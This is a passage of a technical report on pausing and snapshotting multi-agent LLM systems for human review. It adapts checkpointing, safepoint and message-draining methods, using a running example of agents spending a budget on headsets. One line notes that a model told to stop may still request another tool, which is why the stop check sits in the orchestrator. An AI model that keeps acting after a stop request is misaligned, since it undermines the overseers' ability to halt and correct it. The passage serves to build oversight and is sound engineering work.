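| B | 4,000 euros, order drafted at 25 each | 4,000 euros, order drafted at 25 each |
| C | 5,000 euros, price note: 29 | 0 euros, price note: 25 |
| In flight | C's correction to B | nothing |

Both states are consistent, and both add up to 11,000 euros.

If the agents keep vector clocks, B's list at the trigger, (1, 3, 2), gives the causal breakpoint. A's first event was sending the 3,000, and C's first two were finding the price and sending it, so the breakpoint puts A and C in the states just after those events. Fowler and Zwaenepoel attach only the sender's own count to each message. Their algorithm looks up the states B's messages came from, then the states those depended on, and so on until it finds no new ones.

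The causal breakpoint suits the question "Why did B propose this, and was it reasonable?" because it shows the price of 25 euros that B relied on. In the halted state, the price in C's note is 29 euros, and the officer could easily conclude that B had misread the price or made it up. Fowler and Zwaenepoel return to an earlier state because a process that has kept running may have destroyed the information that explains why it sent a message.

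The halted state helps an officer see what would happen if they approved the order. It shows that the price is out of date, that a correction is waiting for B, and that A has 2,000 euros left. An officer who saw only the causal breakpoint might approve the order and add another for 5,000 euros that A can no longer fund. A review tool can provide both views by halting the agents first and then working out the causal breakpoint from the logs.

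The original method restores a process from an older saved state and replays the logged messages. This works only if the process does the same thing again. An agent might not, because a language model given the same input may well answer differently. The replay therefore has to supply the old answers, so *Repair or Resample?* (2026) records every model response and tool result.

If an agent's state is only a stored conversation, the orchestrator can cut the conversation off at the right event. AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message, which also avoids a replay, but Epperson and colleagues accept a restored state that is only close to the original. For an agent that uses a web browser, AGDebugger restores the page's address and scroll position, but not its running scripts.

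Bollig's monitor from the previous section gives a partial view with less overhead. Each message carries chosen values from the latest state of every agent that the sender knows about. If the price note were one of these values, B would still have the 25 when it drafted the order. This works only for values that the developer picked in advance.

The overhead of tracking dependencies was modest even in 1990. Fowler and Zwaenepoel measured overheads of 1 to 14 percent on message passing and less than 4 percent on the running time of a numerical test program.

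### Conditions that hold only briefly

Some interrupts depend on more than one agent. If the condition is a sequence, such as "the security check clears the patch, then someone changes it", agents using Miller and Choi's method pass the condition along with their messages. The agents that could meet the first part watch for it, and the one that meets it passes on the rest. The agent that meets the last part starts the halt.

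Detecting that two things are true at the same time is harder. Suppose B and C both believe they may spend the same 3,000 euros. This is a realistic worry, since *CoAgent* cites an audit of over 200 multi-agent traces in which more than a third of the failures came from misalignment between agents, including agents that used the same resource unaware of each other. The conflict between B and C is not stable, because it ends as soon as one gives up its permission, so a snapshot can miss it entirely. Miller and Choi warn that by the time some process has gathered reports from both agents, it may be too late to halt them in a meaningful state.

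Cooper and Marzullo ask what an observer can establish afterwards. The messages fix the order of some events, but several overall orders usually remain possible. A condition *possibly* held if at least one of these orders passes through a state in which it is true, and *definitely* held if every order does.

For the 3,000 euros, suppose that A first gives B permission to spend the money and later gives it to C.

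| What the messages show | Possibly both? | Definitely both? |
|---|---|---|
| A gave C permission after B confirmed giving its own up | no | no |
| A gave C permission when a timer ran out, and B and C exchanged no messages | yes | no |
| B asked C a question, C answered, and each held permission throughout the exchange | yes | yes |

Each of the two agents goes through three stages (before, during and after its permission), which makes nine combinations. A possible order of events is a path through these combinations that moves one agent at a time. The dangerous combination is the middle one, where both agents hold permission. In the first case, that combination isn't a consistent state. In the second, one path goes through it and another goes around it, with B finishing before C starts. In the third, every path goes through it. B can't have finished before C started, because B still held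 permission when it received an answer that C sent while holding permission. C can't have finished before B started, because B's question reached C while both held permission.

An answer of "possibly" still justifies an interrupt. If the condition describes an error, Cooper and Marzullo consider that answer an almost certain sign of a bug, even if the error didn't occur this time. Here the bug is A's timer. If the answer is "definitely", the officer should look for two orders paid from the same money.

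Both answers concern the past, and the condition may no longer hold by the time the monitor reports one. The officer could then find a halted state in which only C holds permission and nothing looks wrong. Cooper and Marzullo conclude that either the processes must send their relevant state with their reports or a replay must recover it. A review tool should show that earlier state next to the halted one.

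They also define a third term, *currently*, for catching a condition while it holds. Before an agent does anything that could end the condition, it notifies the monitor and waits. This takes little computation, but the waiting changes the agents' timing, which can make the condition more or less likely to arise. When money is involved, prevention seems simpler. If A always waits for B's confirmation before giving C permission, only the first case can occur.

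Checking for "possibly" and "definitely" can take a lot of computation. With *n* agents and up to *k* events each, the number of states to examine can grow as *k*ⁿ. Five agents with 20 events each give 3.2 million states. However, agents need to report only the events that could change the condition, which in this example are two per agent.

Timestamps with a known margin of error, as in the previous section, also help. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) uses them to decide which events could have been simultaneous. If, in the second case, B gave up its permission at 12:00:10 and C received its own at 12:00:40, clocks that agree to within one second rule out an overlap. According to *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks*, detection based on clocks is more efficient than detection based on message order alone,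 under reasonable assumptions.

### A crash during the halt

Suppose A and B halt and save their states, but C crashes before it can save. If A and B have overwritten their previous checkpoints, the stored set now combines their current states with a state of C from perhaps an hour ago. Koo and Toueg, in *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems*, prove that agents can't avoid this danger if every checkpoint is final as soon as they take it, unless they save after every message they send. Their algorithm has two phases:

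1. The initiator saves a tentative checkpoint and asks the other agents to do the same. Each keeps its last permanent checkpoint and answers yes or no.
2. If every answer is yes, the initiator tells the agents to make the new checkpoints permanent and discard the old ones. If any agent refuses or has crashed, all of them discard the tentative checkpoints.

An agent sends no ordinary messages between taking its tentative checkpoint and learning the decision, so the permanent checkpoints are consistent whatever the outcome. The algorithm also makes as few agents as possible save new checkpoints. An agent has to save one only if another agent's new checkpoint records receiving a message that the first agent's last checkpoint doesn't record sending.

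If the initiator crashes before announcing its decision, the other agents have to wait, since an agent that decided on its own might contradict the initiator. An initiator that restarts and finds its own checkpoint still tentative can safely cancel the snapshot, because the other agents are still waiting. Koo and Toueg mention three-phase protocols that avoid the wait but add overhead. The wait matters less for a human review than it did in their setting, since the agents are supposed to be stopped anyway.

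Their algorithm does not save the messages in flight, and they show that a restart can lose one. In the headset example, the lost message could be C's correction of the price. An orchestrator that uses this scheme should also commit the contents of the channels.

### Two interrupts at once

The spending rule may interrupt B just as a person presses "stop" on C. B and C then each raise their halt number from 0 to 1 and send markers with a 1. An agent that has halted for one marker ignores the other, so the agents halt only once, in a single consistent state.

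However, the run is still paused for two reasons, since B's order needs approval and a person has just stopped an agent. The algorithm doesn't record these reasons, so the orchestrator has to store both and hold the run until someone has settled both. Otherwise, approving B's order would restart the agent that the person stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* includes the option of a stop request that names who made it, which would supply this information.

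In Koo and Toueg's algorithm, an agent taking part in one snapshot refuses requests from every other initiator. This protects consistency, but if A and C start snapshots at the same moment and ask each other to take part, each refuses and both snapshots fail. *Concurrent Checkpointing and Recovery in Distributed Systems* (Leu and Bhargava, 1987) instead treats checkpoints and rollbacks as transactions, with defined types of conflict between them. If a single orchestrator starts every snapshot, it can avoid this failure by adding the second interrupt to the halt already under way.

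A number that rises with each interrupt also helps afterwards, by keeping late answers to old requests out of the new work if the interrupt led to a change of plan. In *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), every model request and output carries such a number, and the system publishes an output only if its number is current.

### If the snapshot never completes

Suppose C has not answered when the time limit runs out. A and B have halted, and their states are consistent with each other even without C's. Neither has done anything since it halted, so neither state can include a message that the other has yet to send. Reviewers still don't know C's state, the contents of any messages from C that have not arrived, or what C is doing now.

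The tool should tell the reviewer plainly which agents have halted and which may still be working, for example, "A and B halted at 14:02. C last responded at 14:01 and may still be working." C's last saved state and the last complete snapshot can also help if the tool shows the time of each and doesn't present C's saved state as part of the current record. Most urgently, the reviewer needs to know which tools C can still use without approval.

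The officer can reject B's order immediately, because nothing C is doing could make it necessary to place the order now. The officer should wait before approving it, because the price came from C and the correction may be among the messages that have not arrived.

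## Safepoints: where an agent can be stopped

The snapshot and halting algorithms assume that each agent can record its own state in a single step. Often an agent cannot, because it is in the middle of an operation. If C is rewriting a price list when the order to halt arrives, the file contains a mix of old and new prices, and a copy would match neither the old list nor the finished one. C first has to reach a safepoint, a point in its execution where its state is complete and interpretable.

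Ordinary programs have the same problem. Languages such as Java and Go have a runtime, software that manages a program's memory while it runs. The runtime sometimes has to stop all of the program's threads, the parts that run at the same time. The solutions fit agents fairly well, but a thread usually reaches a safepoint in a fraction of a millisecond, while an agent can take ten minutes.

### Why a garbage collector has to stop threads

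A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer uses. To find what is still in use, it starts from the pointers (memory addresses) that each thread is working with and follows them from object to object. If it misses a pointer, it may free data that a thread still needs.

*Stop and Go* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons why a thread can't stop at just any instruction for garbage collection. First, a processor register contains only a number, and the runtime needs a table to tell whether that number is a pointer at that point in the program. These tables take up space, so most runtimes keep them only for selected points. An earlier system cited in the paper covered every instruction and had tables up to 20 percent of the size of the compiled code. Second, some operations take several instructions. A thread that stores a pointer may also have to notify the collector,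 and if it stopped between the two steps, the collector would misread the memory.

Neither problem arises at a safepoint, according to OpenJDK's *HotSpot Runtime Overview*, which documents a widely used Java runtime. No thread can be halfway through changing the program's objects, and the garbage collector can safely examine every thread's stack, which records the procedures the thread hasn't finished.

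Agesen (1998) points out in *GC Points in a Threaded Environment* that the thread that triggers a garbage collection is already at a suitable stopping point, because its request for memory has just failed. The other threads must keep running until they reach one. The same difference arises when a rule interrupts a group of agents. If the spending rule is part of the payment call, agent B is at a known point when the rule interrupts it, but A and C could be at any point in their work.

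### Polling

HotSpot relies on threads to stop themselves. It sets a signal, and every thread checks for it at certain points, such as the return from a procedure or the end of a pass through a loop. This check is called a poll.

Lin and colleagues counted about 100 million polls per second in a set of Java test programs. Only about one in 20,000 led to a stop, so a poll has to take very little time when no stop is needed. An explicit test of a variable slowed the programs by 1.9 percent on average. A read from a memory page, which the runtime makes unreadable when the threads should stop, slowed them by 1.2 percent. But the read is slower when a stop comes, because the operating system has to handle the resulting error. 95 percent of the measured stops took less than about 0.08 milliseconds with the explicit test and less than about 0.2 milliseconds with the memory page. Lin and colleagues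 prefer the explicit test overall.

For agents, a poll is a line in the orchestrator that checks for a stop request before each model request and each tool call. It takes almost no time compared with a model call, so developers have no reason to limit the number of polls. However, minutes can pass between polls. The check also belongs in the orchestrator's code rather than in the agent's instructions, since a model told to stop may still request another tool.

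### Threads that are already waiting

Some threads can't poll when the signal comes. One may be blocked, waiting for another thread to release something. Another may be running native code, which is written in a language such as C and lies outside the runtime's control. According to comments in HotSpot's source code, published by Oracle, the runtime doesn't wait for either of them. A blocked thread stays blocked until the safepoint is over. A thread in native code may keep running, but it stops when it tries to return to Java code. *HotSpot Handshaking* (Ehn, 2020) therefore lists both states as safe, and only threads running Java code or the runtime's own code as unsafe.

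This is sound because a thread in either state can't change what the collector reads. Similarly, while an agent waits for a model's answer, its conversation and files don't change. The orchestrator can therefore count the agent as stopped immediately, provided it holds the answer back until the stop is over. However, the orchestrator can't count a waiting agent as stopped if the model provider runs tools on its own servers during the request and those tools can write to files that other agents read.

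### One slow thread delays all the others

The time to safepoint is the delay between the request to stop and the last thread stopping. Ehn puts it at around 200 microseconds for HotSpot. Processors whose threads stop early are idle for the rest of that time.

Up to version 1.10, the programming language Go could stop its threads, called goroutines, only at function calls, so a goroutine in a long loop without calls could hold up the entire program. Clements, in *Proposal*, describes extreme cases in which a program froze permanently because one goroutine was looping until a value changed and the goroutine that should have changed it never ran. Adding polls to loops would have solved this, but it slowed a large set of test programs by 7.8 percent on average. Clements instead proposed using an operating system signal to interrupt a goroutine at almost any instruction. If the signal arrives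 at an unsafe point, the runtime lets the goroutine continue and tries again later. The improvement came in version 1.14, according to an article on DZone.

HotSpot has a different remedy for long loops. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference, show a loop that the compiler has split into chunks of 1,000 iterations, so the thread needs to poll only between chunks.

A runtime can also avoid stopping everything at once. OpenJDK's *JEP 312* (2017) introduced handshakes, in which each thread performs a short operation at its own safepoint and continues without waiting for the others. This suits questions about a single thread or agent, such as what C is planning to do next. It doesn't produce a consistent snapshot of several agents, because it reads each one at a different moment.

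### Quiescence

A stopped agent may still have to finish an exchange with another agent. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, studied how to add, remove or replace the components of a distributed system while it runs. For this they require a component to be quiescent, which is stricter than being at a safepoint. The component must be idle and have no unfinished transaction that another component needs it to complete. A transaction here is an exchange that one component starts and both must complete.

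Suppose A has asked B to set aside 3,000 euros for a purchase. B has confirmed the reservation but has not yet told A whether it spent or released the money. B is now between two steps and its state is complete, so an officer can stop it and read its record, which shows the open reservation. But if the officer replaces B with an agent that uses a better model, the new agent may have no information about the reservation, and A will then wait indefinitely for an answer.

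A safepoint is therefore enough for reading an agent's state and continuing from it later, but replacing or deleting the agent requires quiescence or a careful handover of all its outstanding obligations. Quiescence takes longer to reach than a safepoint because it depends on other agents. The orchestrator has to keep A and C from starting new exchanges with B while B finishes the old ones.

### Four places to stop an agent

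An agent's work consists of turns. In each turn, the model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the orchestrator carries out any tool calls in the response. A stop could therefore take effect at four places.

| Where the agent stops | What is complete | What is missing or lost | What the stop has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| During token generation | All earlier responses and tool results | The partial response, if the orchestrator cancels it | Almost nothing |
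| Between tool calls | The response and the results so far | The calls that have not started, unless the record lists them | The calls now running |
| Between model turns | The response and all its tool results | Nothing of the agent's own | The rest of the turn |
| Between supersteps | All the steps that the orchestrator scheduled in the round, for every agent | Work outside the orchestrator, such as remote jobs | The slowest agent in the round |

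Reading a partial response is dangerous, and acting on it is worse, because it may break off at "order 10" when the model was about to write "order 100 headsets". If the orchestrator cancels the request, it should discard the fragment and record the request as unanswered. Cancelling wastes the tokens generated so far, and repeating the request may well produce a different answer. Letting the model finish and holding back the complete response avoids both problems, and it rarely causes a delay because the agent already counts as stopped.

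Stopping an agent after it completes a response but before the first tool call runs is especially useful for approvals. The officer can then read B's complete order and see exactly what B proposes to do before any of it happens. Stopping later in the same turn is also safe, but the record must show which calls have run. If B's response requests a payment and a confirmation email, and B is stopped after the payment, B could pay again on restart unless the record shows that the payment call has already run.

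A turn boundary is easier to save and explain because the conversation contains a result for every call, but the wait is longer if one response requests many calls. Stopping between supersteps takes longest, though a framework that works in rounds would make the faster agents wait for the slowest one anyway. For an urgent stop, the boundary between tool calls seems best, since it is the earliest point at which no tool is halfway through changing something.

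### A lock between tool calls and snapshots

If the orchestrator checks for a stop request only before each tool call, a request can arrive after the check but before the tool starts, and the tool will run anyway. Clements describes a similar danger in Go, where a goroutine must not stop between checking whether a garbage collection is under way and making the write that depends on the result.

A lock with two modes closes the gap. Any number of users can hold it in shared mode at the same time, but only one can hold it in exclusive mode, and only when nobody else holds it at all. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, coordinate snapshots and tool calls in this way:

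1. Every tool call takes the lock in shared mode before it starts, so tools can still run in parallel.
2. A snapshot requests the lock in exclusive mode. It waits for the running calls to finish, and new calls have to wait for the snapshot.
3. When the last running call has released the lock, the snapshot takes it and copies the state.
4. The snapshot releases the lock, and the waiting calls start.

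Once a snapshot is requested, new tool calls have to wait, even if the snapshot hasn't started yet. Otherwise, five busy agents could delay it indefinitely, since at least one of them almost always has a tool running. A call should also keep the lock until the orchestrator has stored its result. If it releases the lock earlier, a snapshot can show a changed file without the result that explains the change.

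Model requests don't need the lock, so models can keep generating while the snapshot copies the agents' files. If a response arrives during the copying, the orchestrator holds it back. The orchestrator must also prevent agents from starting or deleting subagents during the stop. HotSpot similarly locks its list of threads before counting them.

The orchestrator can stop the agents for a review by keeping the exclusive lock until the officer decides. This blocks harmless tools as well as risky ones, which may be too strict for a review that lasts an afternoon.

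### When a parent waits for a parked subagent

The lock can cause a deadlock if agents call other agents as tools. Suppose A asks a subagent, D, to write a report on suppliers:

1. A calls D as a tool and holds the lock in shared mode until D delivers the report.
2. The officer interrupts the run, and the snapshot requests the lock in exclusive mode.
3. D wants to search for another supplier, but new tool calls have to wait, so D is parked.

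The snapshot can't start until A's call finishes, A's call can't finish until D delivers the report, and D can't continue until the snapshot is over. All three wait forever, even though neither agent is doing anything that would make a snapshot unsafe.

The remedy is to treat A as HotSpot treats a blocked thread. A releases the lock before waiting for D and takes it again before adding D's report to its own conversation. While D works, only D's own tool calls hold the lock. The snapshot can then go ahead and record that A is waiting for a report, D is about to run a search, and A's request is still open. The same rule should apply when an agent waits for a message from another agent or for an answer from a person, who may be away.

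The orchestrator could instead let D finish its report before stopping it. This follows the logic of quiescence, since D owes A the report, and it leaves less unfinished work in the record. But D may need another half hour and can spend money in that time. A time limit would also break the deadlock, but every such stop would then take the full limit, and the officer would see a healthy agent reported as unresponsive.

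### Saving an agent while the model is working

Once an agent is at a safepoint, saving its state can be very fast. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox, an isolated environment for an agent's commands and files, that takes a checkpoint between two actions, while the agent is waiting for the model anyway. The sandbox is designed for search, in which a coding agent, for example, tries one way to fix a bug, then goes back to an earlier state and tries another. This requires saving and restoring its state constantly.

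When the agent has finished an action, it has no operation in progress and no half-written file. DeltaBox then does the following:

1. It makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and the system copies a piece of memory only when one of the two changes it.
2. It makes the current layer of changed files read-only and puts a new, empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer.
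3. In the background, it writes a durable copy of the process to disk.
4. It registers the checkpoint only at the end, so a crash halfway through can't leave a partial checkpoint that someone might restore.

The first two steps happen before the agent's next action, so the memory and the files belong to the same moment. A separate program holds the connection to the model, so the request continues during the checkpoint. The program stores the answer until the agent is ready for it.

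The method is fast because little changes from one step to the next. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed 12.2 percent of the process's memory and about 0.005 percent of its file data. They tested DeltaBox on recorded searches for fixes to real software, from large projects such as Django to small tools. Each search had 30 rounds and averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores.

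| | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

With DeltaBox, agents didn't have to wait for checkpoints, because each one finished before the model answered. If the frozen duplicate was no longer in memory, restoring from disk took 9.29 milliseconds. In 12 searches that Dong and colleagues replayed in full, saving and restoring with DeltaBox added 1 to 2 percent to the time for model calls and actions. It added 64 to 86 percent with E2B and 74 to 104 percent with CubeSandbox, both of which save entire virtual machines.

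Taking a checkpoint in 10 milliseconds rather than a second makes it practical for an orchestrator to take one after every action, though the time saved hardly matters in itself for a human review. If an interrupt arrives during a long tool call by C, the officer can at least read C's state from just before that call.

The timings start when the agent is already at a safepoint, so they don't include the wait for a running tool. DeltaBox can also save an agent whose other threads or child programs are still active, using the copy on disk. The programs can resume where they were from such a copy, but it consists of raw memory, which a finance officer can't interpret. DeltaBox keeps one agent's memory and files consistent with each other, but a team of agents still needs markers or a common lock to keep its checkpoints consistent.

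### Five agents, one of them slow

The wait for running tools usually dominates the time to safepoint. Consider five agents at the moment when an officer presses "stop".

| Agent | What it is doing | Time to its next safepoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storing a result | 0.4 seconds |
| 2 | Searching a catalogue | 3 seconds |
| 3 | Writing a set of files | 12 seconds |
| 4 | Running software tests | 45 seconds |
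| 5 | Waiting for an analysis on a remote server | 600 seconds |

If the orchestrator waits for all five agents, the officer gets the snapshot after 600 seconds. Agent 1 is idle for 599.6 of those seconds, agent 2 for 597, agent 3 for 588 and agent 4 for 555. A single stop therefore wastes 2,339.6 seconds, or about 39 minutes, of agent time.

The orchestrator can instead record agent 5's call as in flight and count the agent as stopped from the start, as HotSpot does with a thread in native code. Agent 4 is then the last to stop, after 45 seconds, which makes the stop more than 13 times as fast. The idle times are 44.6, 42, 33, 0 and 45 seconds, a total of 164.6. Agent 5 arguably loses no time, since its analysis continues, and the total would then be 119.6 seconds.

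Recording agent 4's tests as in flight too would reduce the wait to 12 seconds and the idle time to 44.6 agent-seconds. But tests often write temporary files and reports into the agents' workspace, so files could change while the snapshot copies them. The remote analysis can't access the workspace, and it affects the agents only through its result, which the orchestrator can hold back. A tool call can be recorded as in flight only if it can't change anything in the snapshot except through its result. The next section covers what to do with the result when it arrives.

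Slow calls matter more as teams grow. If each agent independently spends 5 percent of its time in calls that last several minutes, the chance that at least one agent is in such a call when a stop is requested is 23 percent with 5 agents and 92 percent with 50. Developers should decide in advance which tools qualify. HotSpot's optional time limit wouldn't help, because it only prints a warning while the runtime keeps waiting. An orchestrator that waits 60 seconds before giving up on agent 5 also wastes 15 seconds, because the other four agents have all stopped after 45.

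If the ten-minute analysis did write to the workspace, the developers could split it into batches, as HotSpot does with long loops. With 20 batches of 30 seconds each, agent 5 would reach a safepoint within 30 seconds, and the tests would again be the slowest part of the stop.

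## Messages and tool calls still in flight

When every agent has reached a safepoint, some messages may still be on their way and some tools may still be working, like agent 5's ten-minute analysis on a remote server. The snapshot has to account for each of them exactly once. For messages between agents, there are three ways to do this:

- **Drain.** The agents stop sending, and the receivers take in everything still on its way.
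- **Save.** The snapshot includes a copy of every message in flight, as the marker algorithm's channel records do. After a restart, the orchestrator delivers the copies.
- **Resend.** Each sender keeps copies of its messages and sends them again after a restart.

Each method can lose a message or deliver it twice. Suppose A's payment of 3,000 euros to B is in flight when the agents stop. Losing it would again give the wrong total of 8,000 euros, and delivering it twice would again give 14,000 euros.

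| Method | The payment disappears if | B receives it twice if |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | The orchestrator declares the channel empty too early | B takes it in, but A gets no acknowledgement and sends it again |
| Save | B stops recording the channel before the payment arrives | The run continues without a restart, and B gets both the copy and the original |
| Resend | A deletes its copy once B has the payment, and B then goes back to an earlier state | B's saved state already includes the payment when A sends it again |

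To resend safely, A must keep its copy until B has durably saved a state that includes the payment. Numbering the messages prevents duplicates. Carbone, Fóra and colleagues (2015), in *Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows*, suggest that receivers discard any record whose number they have already passed. B must save its balance together with the number of the last message it processed. A must also resend the stored text rather than ask its model to write the message again, because the new version may contain a different amount under the same number.

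### How counters show that a channel is empty

A quiet channel may still hold a slow message. The agents can check by comparing the number of messages sent and received on each channel, as in Lai and Yang's deadlock test. Once all agents have stopped sending, the sent counts are final, while the received counts rise as the last messages arrive. If A has sent B 12 messages and B has received 11, one is still missing. If it doesn't arrive within a time limit, the message numbers show which one A must resend.

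The agents must stop sending before they report their counts. Suppose C reports that it has sent nothing, then sends B a message, which B receives. A has also sent B a message, which hasn't arrived. The reports add up to one message sent and one received, so the totals match despite the message still in flight. Separate counts for each channel would reveal the error.

Agents should also store arriving messages without acting on them, because every reply would put another message in flight, and two agents in conversation might never finish draining. The snapshot must then include the unread messages as part of the receiver's state.

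### DMTCP: draining network connections

Ansel, Arya and Cooperman, in *DMTCP*, present a tool that saves a computation running on many Linux machines without any change to the programs. Data under way between two programs may sit in the operating system's network buffers, where a copy of the programs' own memory would miss it. DMTCP therefore empties the buffers first:

1. A coordinator requests a checkpoint, and every process suspends its threads.
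2. If several processes share a connection, they settle which of them is responsible for it.
3. The responsible process at each end sends a special token through the connection. It then reads until it finds the token from the other end.
4. Each process writes its memory to disk, including the data it has just read.
5. Each receiver sends that data back to the original sender, which transmits it again and so refills the buffers.
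6. The threads resume.

DMTCP uses all three methods: it drains the connections, saves the data that was in them and has the senders resend it. All processes complete one step before any of them starts the next. The connection preserves order, so the token arrives after all data sent before it, and no counters are needed. After a restart from disk, the processes reconnect and then continue with step 5.

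Ansel and colleagues timed the steps for a numerical benchmark on eight machines.

| Step | Plain | Compressed | Compressed, written in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend threads | 0.025 s | 0.022 s | 0.025 s |
| Drain connections | 0.102 s | 0.102 s | 0.102 s |
| Write to disk | 0.633 s | 3.940 s | 0.062 s |
| Refill buffers | 0.001 s | 0.001 s | 0.002 s |
| Total | 0.763 s | 4.067 s | 0.192 s |

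Draining is fast because network buffers tend to hold only tens of kilobytes, but both ends of a connection have to run DMTCP. DMTCP could drain the connections between agents on a company's own machines, but not one to a payment provider, which would not send the token.

### Flink: waiting for barriers or overtaking the queue

Apache Flink is a system for processing continuous streams of data, such as card payments. A Flink program consists of tasks that pass records to one another. Carbone and colleagues built its original checkpoint method, which drains the channels without stopping the whole program:

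1. A coordinator regularly inserts a barrier, a kind of marker, at every source of data.
2. Each source saves its state and forwards the barrier.
3. When a barrier reaches a task on one input, the task stops reading that input. It keeps reading the others until their barriers arrive too.
4. The task saves its state, forwards the barrier and resumes reading all its inputs.

The waiting in step 3 is called alignment. When the task saves its state, it has processed everything ahead of the barriers and nothing behind them, so the checkpoint doesn't need to include messages from the channels. Users can skip alignment if they accept that some records count twice after a restart (Heise and Ewen, 2020, *From Aligned to Unaligned Checkpoints*). A newer, unaligned method avoids both the wait and the duplicates by saving the messages in flight.

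Suppose C adds up expenses that A and B report. A's barrier has reached C, and A sent a report of 200 euros after it. B sent a report of 500 euros and then its barrier, which has not reached C yet.

| Method | C's saved total includes | Saved as in flight | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 500 | nothing | A sends the 200 again, and C counts each report once |
| Alignment skipped | 500 and possibly 200 | nothing | A sends the 200 again, and C may count it twice |
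| Unaligned | neither | 500 | C gets the 500 from the checkpoint and the 200 from A |

Agents usually answer each other, which creates loops. Plain alignment would deadlock in a loop, because agent A would wait for B's barrier while B waited for A's. In Carbone and colleagues' solution, a task doesn't wait for barriers on the channels that close a loop, but logs the messages that arrive on them until the barrier returns. In a team where every agent can write to every other, many channels close a loop, so aligned barriers would avoid much less logging.

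Carbone and colleagues tested the method with a billion records. On ten machines, it slowed the program much less than a method that paused the whole program for one or two seconds per snapshot, especially when snapshots were frequent. With a snapshot every three seconds, performance scaled linearly up to 40 machines.

Barriers can be delayed because they queue with the data. According to Heise and Ewen, barriers normally align within milliseconds, but a checkpoint can time out if one task can't keep up. Agents are slow enough for this to matter. If agent B needs ten minutes per message and has five waiting, a barrier behind them takes 50 minutes to reach it.

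In Apache Flink's design proposal for unaligned checkpoints, a task forwards a barrier as soon as it arrives, ahead of queued messages, and saves the messages that the barrier overtakes. In an earlier example, the snapshot was 3,000 euros short because a marker overtook A's payment. With unaligned checkpoints, the payment would be among the saved messages.

The developers tested two prototypes on a cluster with one deliberately slow task. As that task got slower, checkpoint times stayed stable with both prototypes but tended to rise with the aligned method. The prototype that saved messages only during a checkpoint reduced performance by 10 percent. The other saved them continuously and finished checkpoints in under a second when the slowdown was severe, but it limited throughput so much that the developers rejected it. They warned that the saved messages could take up a couple of gigabytes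 per task.

The proposal aimed to make unaligned checkpoints the default one release after their introduction, but Apache Flink's *Checkpointing under backpressure* still describes them as an option that users have to turn on, available since version 1.11. Users can also set a time limit, such as 30 seconds, so that each checkpoint starts aligned and switches to unaligned if it hasn't finished by then. Even an unaligned checkpoint has to wait for a task to finish its current record, much as an agent first has to reach a safepoint.

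For agents, saving the messages seems better than having the agents process them all before the snapshot. The messages are mostly short texts that take up almost no storage, while working through a queue may take an agent many minutes and may cost money. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for example, includes the messages waiting for the next superstep in its checkpoints.

### Tool calls without a reply

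Outside services keep running when the agents stop, and they send no tokens or message counts. A tool call can also change something in the world, so the reviewer needs to know whether it is still open and what it has done.

Suppose B asks a payment provider to pay a supplier 2,500 euros, and after 30 seconds there is no reply.

| What has happened | Has the supplier been paid? | If the orchestrator repeats the call | If it assumes the call failed |
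|---|---|---|---|
| The provider has not started | No | Two payments, if the first request still arrives | Wrong, if the request still arrives |
| The provider is working on it | Not yet | Probably two payments | Probably an unrecorded payment |
| The provider has paid, and the reply is late or lost | Yes | Two payments | An unrecorded payment |
| The call has failed | No | One payment, if the cause of the failure is gone | Correct |

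The orchestrator can't tell these cases apart because in each one it sent a request and received no reply. Waiting longer makes some cases less likely but doesn't rule them out. Asking the provider to confirm receipt doesn't solve the problem either, since the confirmation can get lost too.

The orchestrator can start to narrow the doubt by giving each call a unique identifier and saving it before sending the call. If it saved the identifier afterwards, a crash in between could leave a payment missing from the record. The identifier also lets the orchestrator match a late reply to its call.

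If the service accepts status queries, the orchestrator can check what happened to the call. A status of "completed" or "failed" usually gives the outcome, while "working" shows only that the request arrived. "Unknown" is harder to interpret, because the request may still be under way or the service may have deleted its record.

An idempotency key goes further by giving the service itself an identifier for recognising repeats. When the service first receives a key, it does the work and stores the reply. If the same key arrives again, it returns the stored reply without paying twice. The orchestrator can then safely repeat the call in all four cases, provided that it reuses the original key and the service keeps its keys for longer than the review lasts. If a restarted agent runs its model again to choose the next step, the model may request the same payment as a new call with a new key, a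 problem covered in a later section.

During a review, the orchestrator can make status queries but should not repeat a gated call, even with an idempotency key. If the first request never arrived, the repeat would make the payment while the officer is still deciding.

### A model response cut off half-way

A broken connection can also cut off a model's response. The orchestrator should normally discard the partial response, as it would after a cancelled request. Repeating the request is usually harmless, because it changes nothing outside the orchestrator unless the model provider runs its own tools. The orchestrator should record the second attempt.

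However, the orchestrator has to keep the fragment and mark it as incomplete if it starts each tool call as soon as the model has finished writing that call, before the response is complete. Suppose B's response requests a payment and then a confirmation email, and the connection breaks in the middle of the email request. The payment may already be under way, and the fragment is the only record of why B requested it. If the orchestrator discards the fragment and calls the model again, the model's context will contain no sign of the first payment, so the model may well request another.

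### Tool calls and tasks in MCP

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which the orchestrator's side is the client and the tool's side is the server. The July 2026 revision removed the option of resuming a broken response stream (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The client must instead send the request again with a new ID, so the request ID can't serve as an idempotency key. This makes broken connections simpler to handle but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what happened to the original request.

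Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires a server reached over HTTP to treat a client's disconnection as cancelling the request. The server should then stop working on the request, but it may already have finished or be unable to stop. If the tool runs as a local program, the client must send an explicit message to cancel.

An orchestrator that pauses its agents by closing their connections therefore cancels every open call, including the analysis that agent 5 was waiting for. A timeout that expires while the officer is reading also cancels its call. To keep a call running through the pause, the orchestrator can leave its connection open and set a longer timeout. The protocol recommends making timeouts adjustable for each request.

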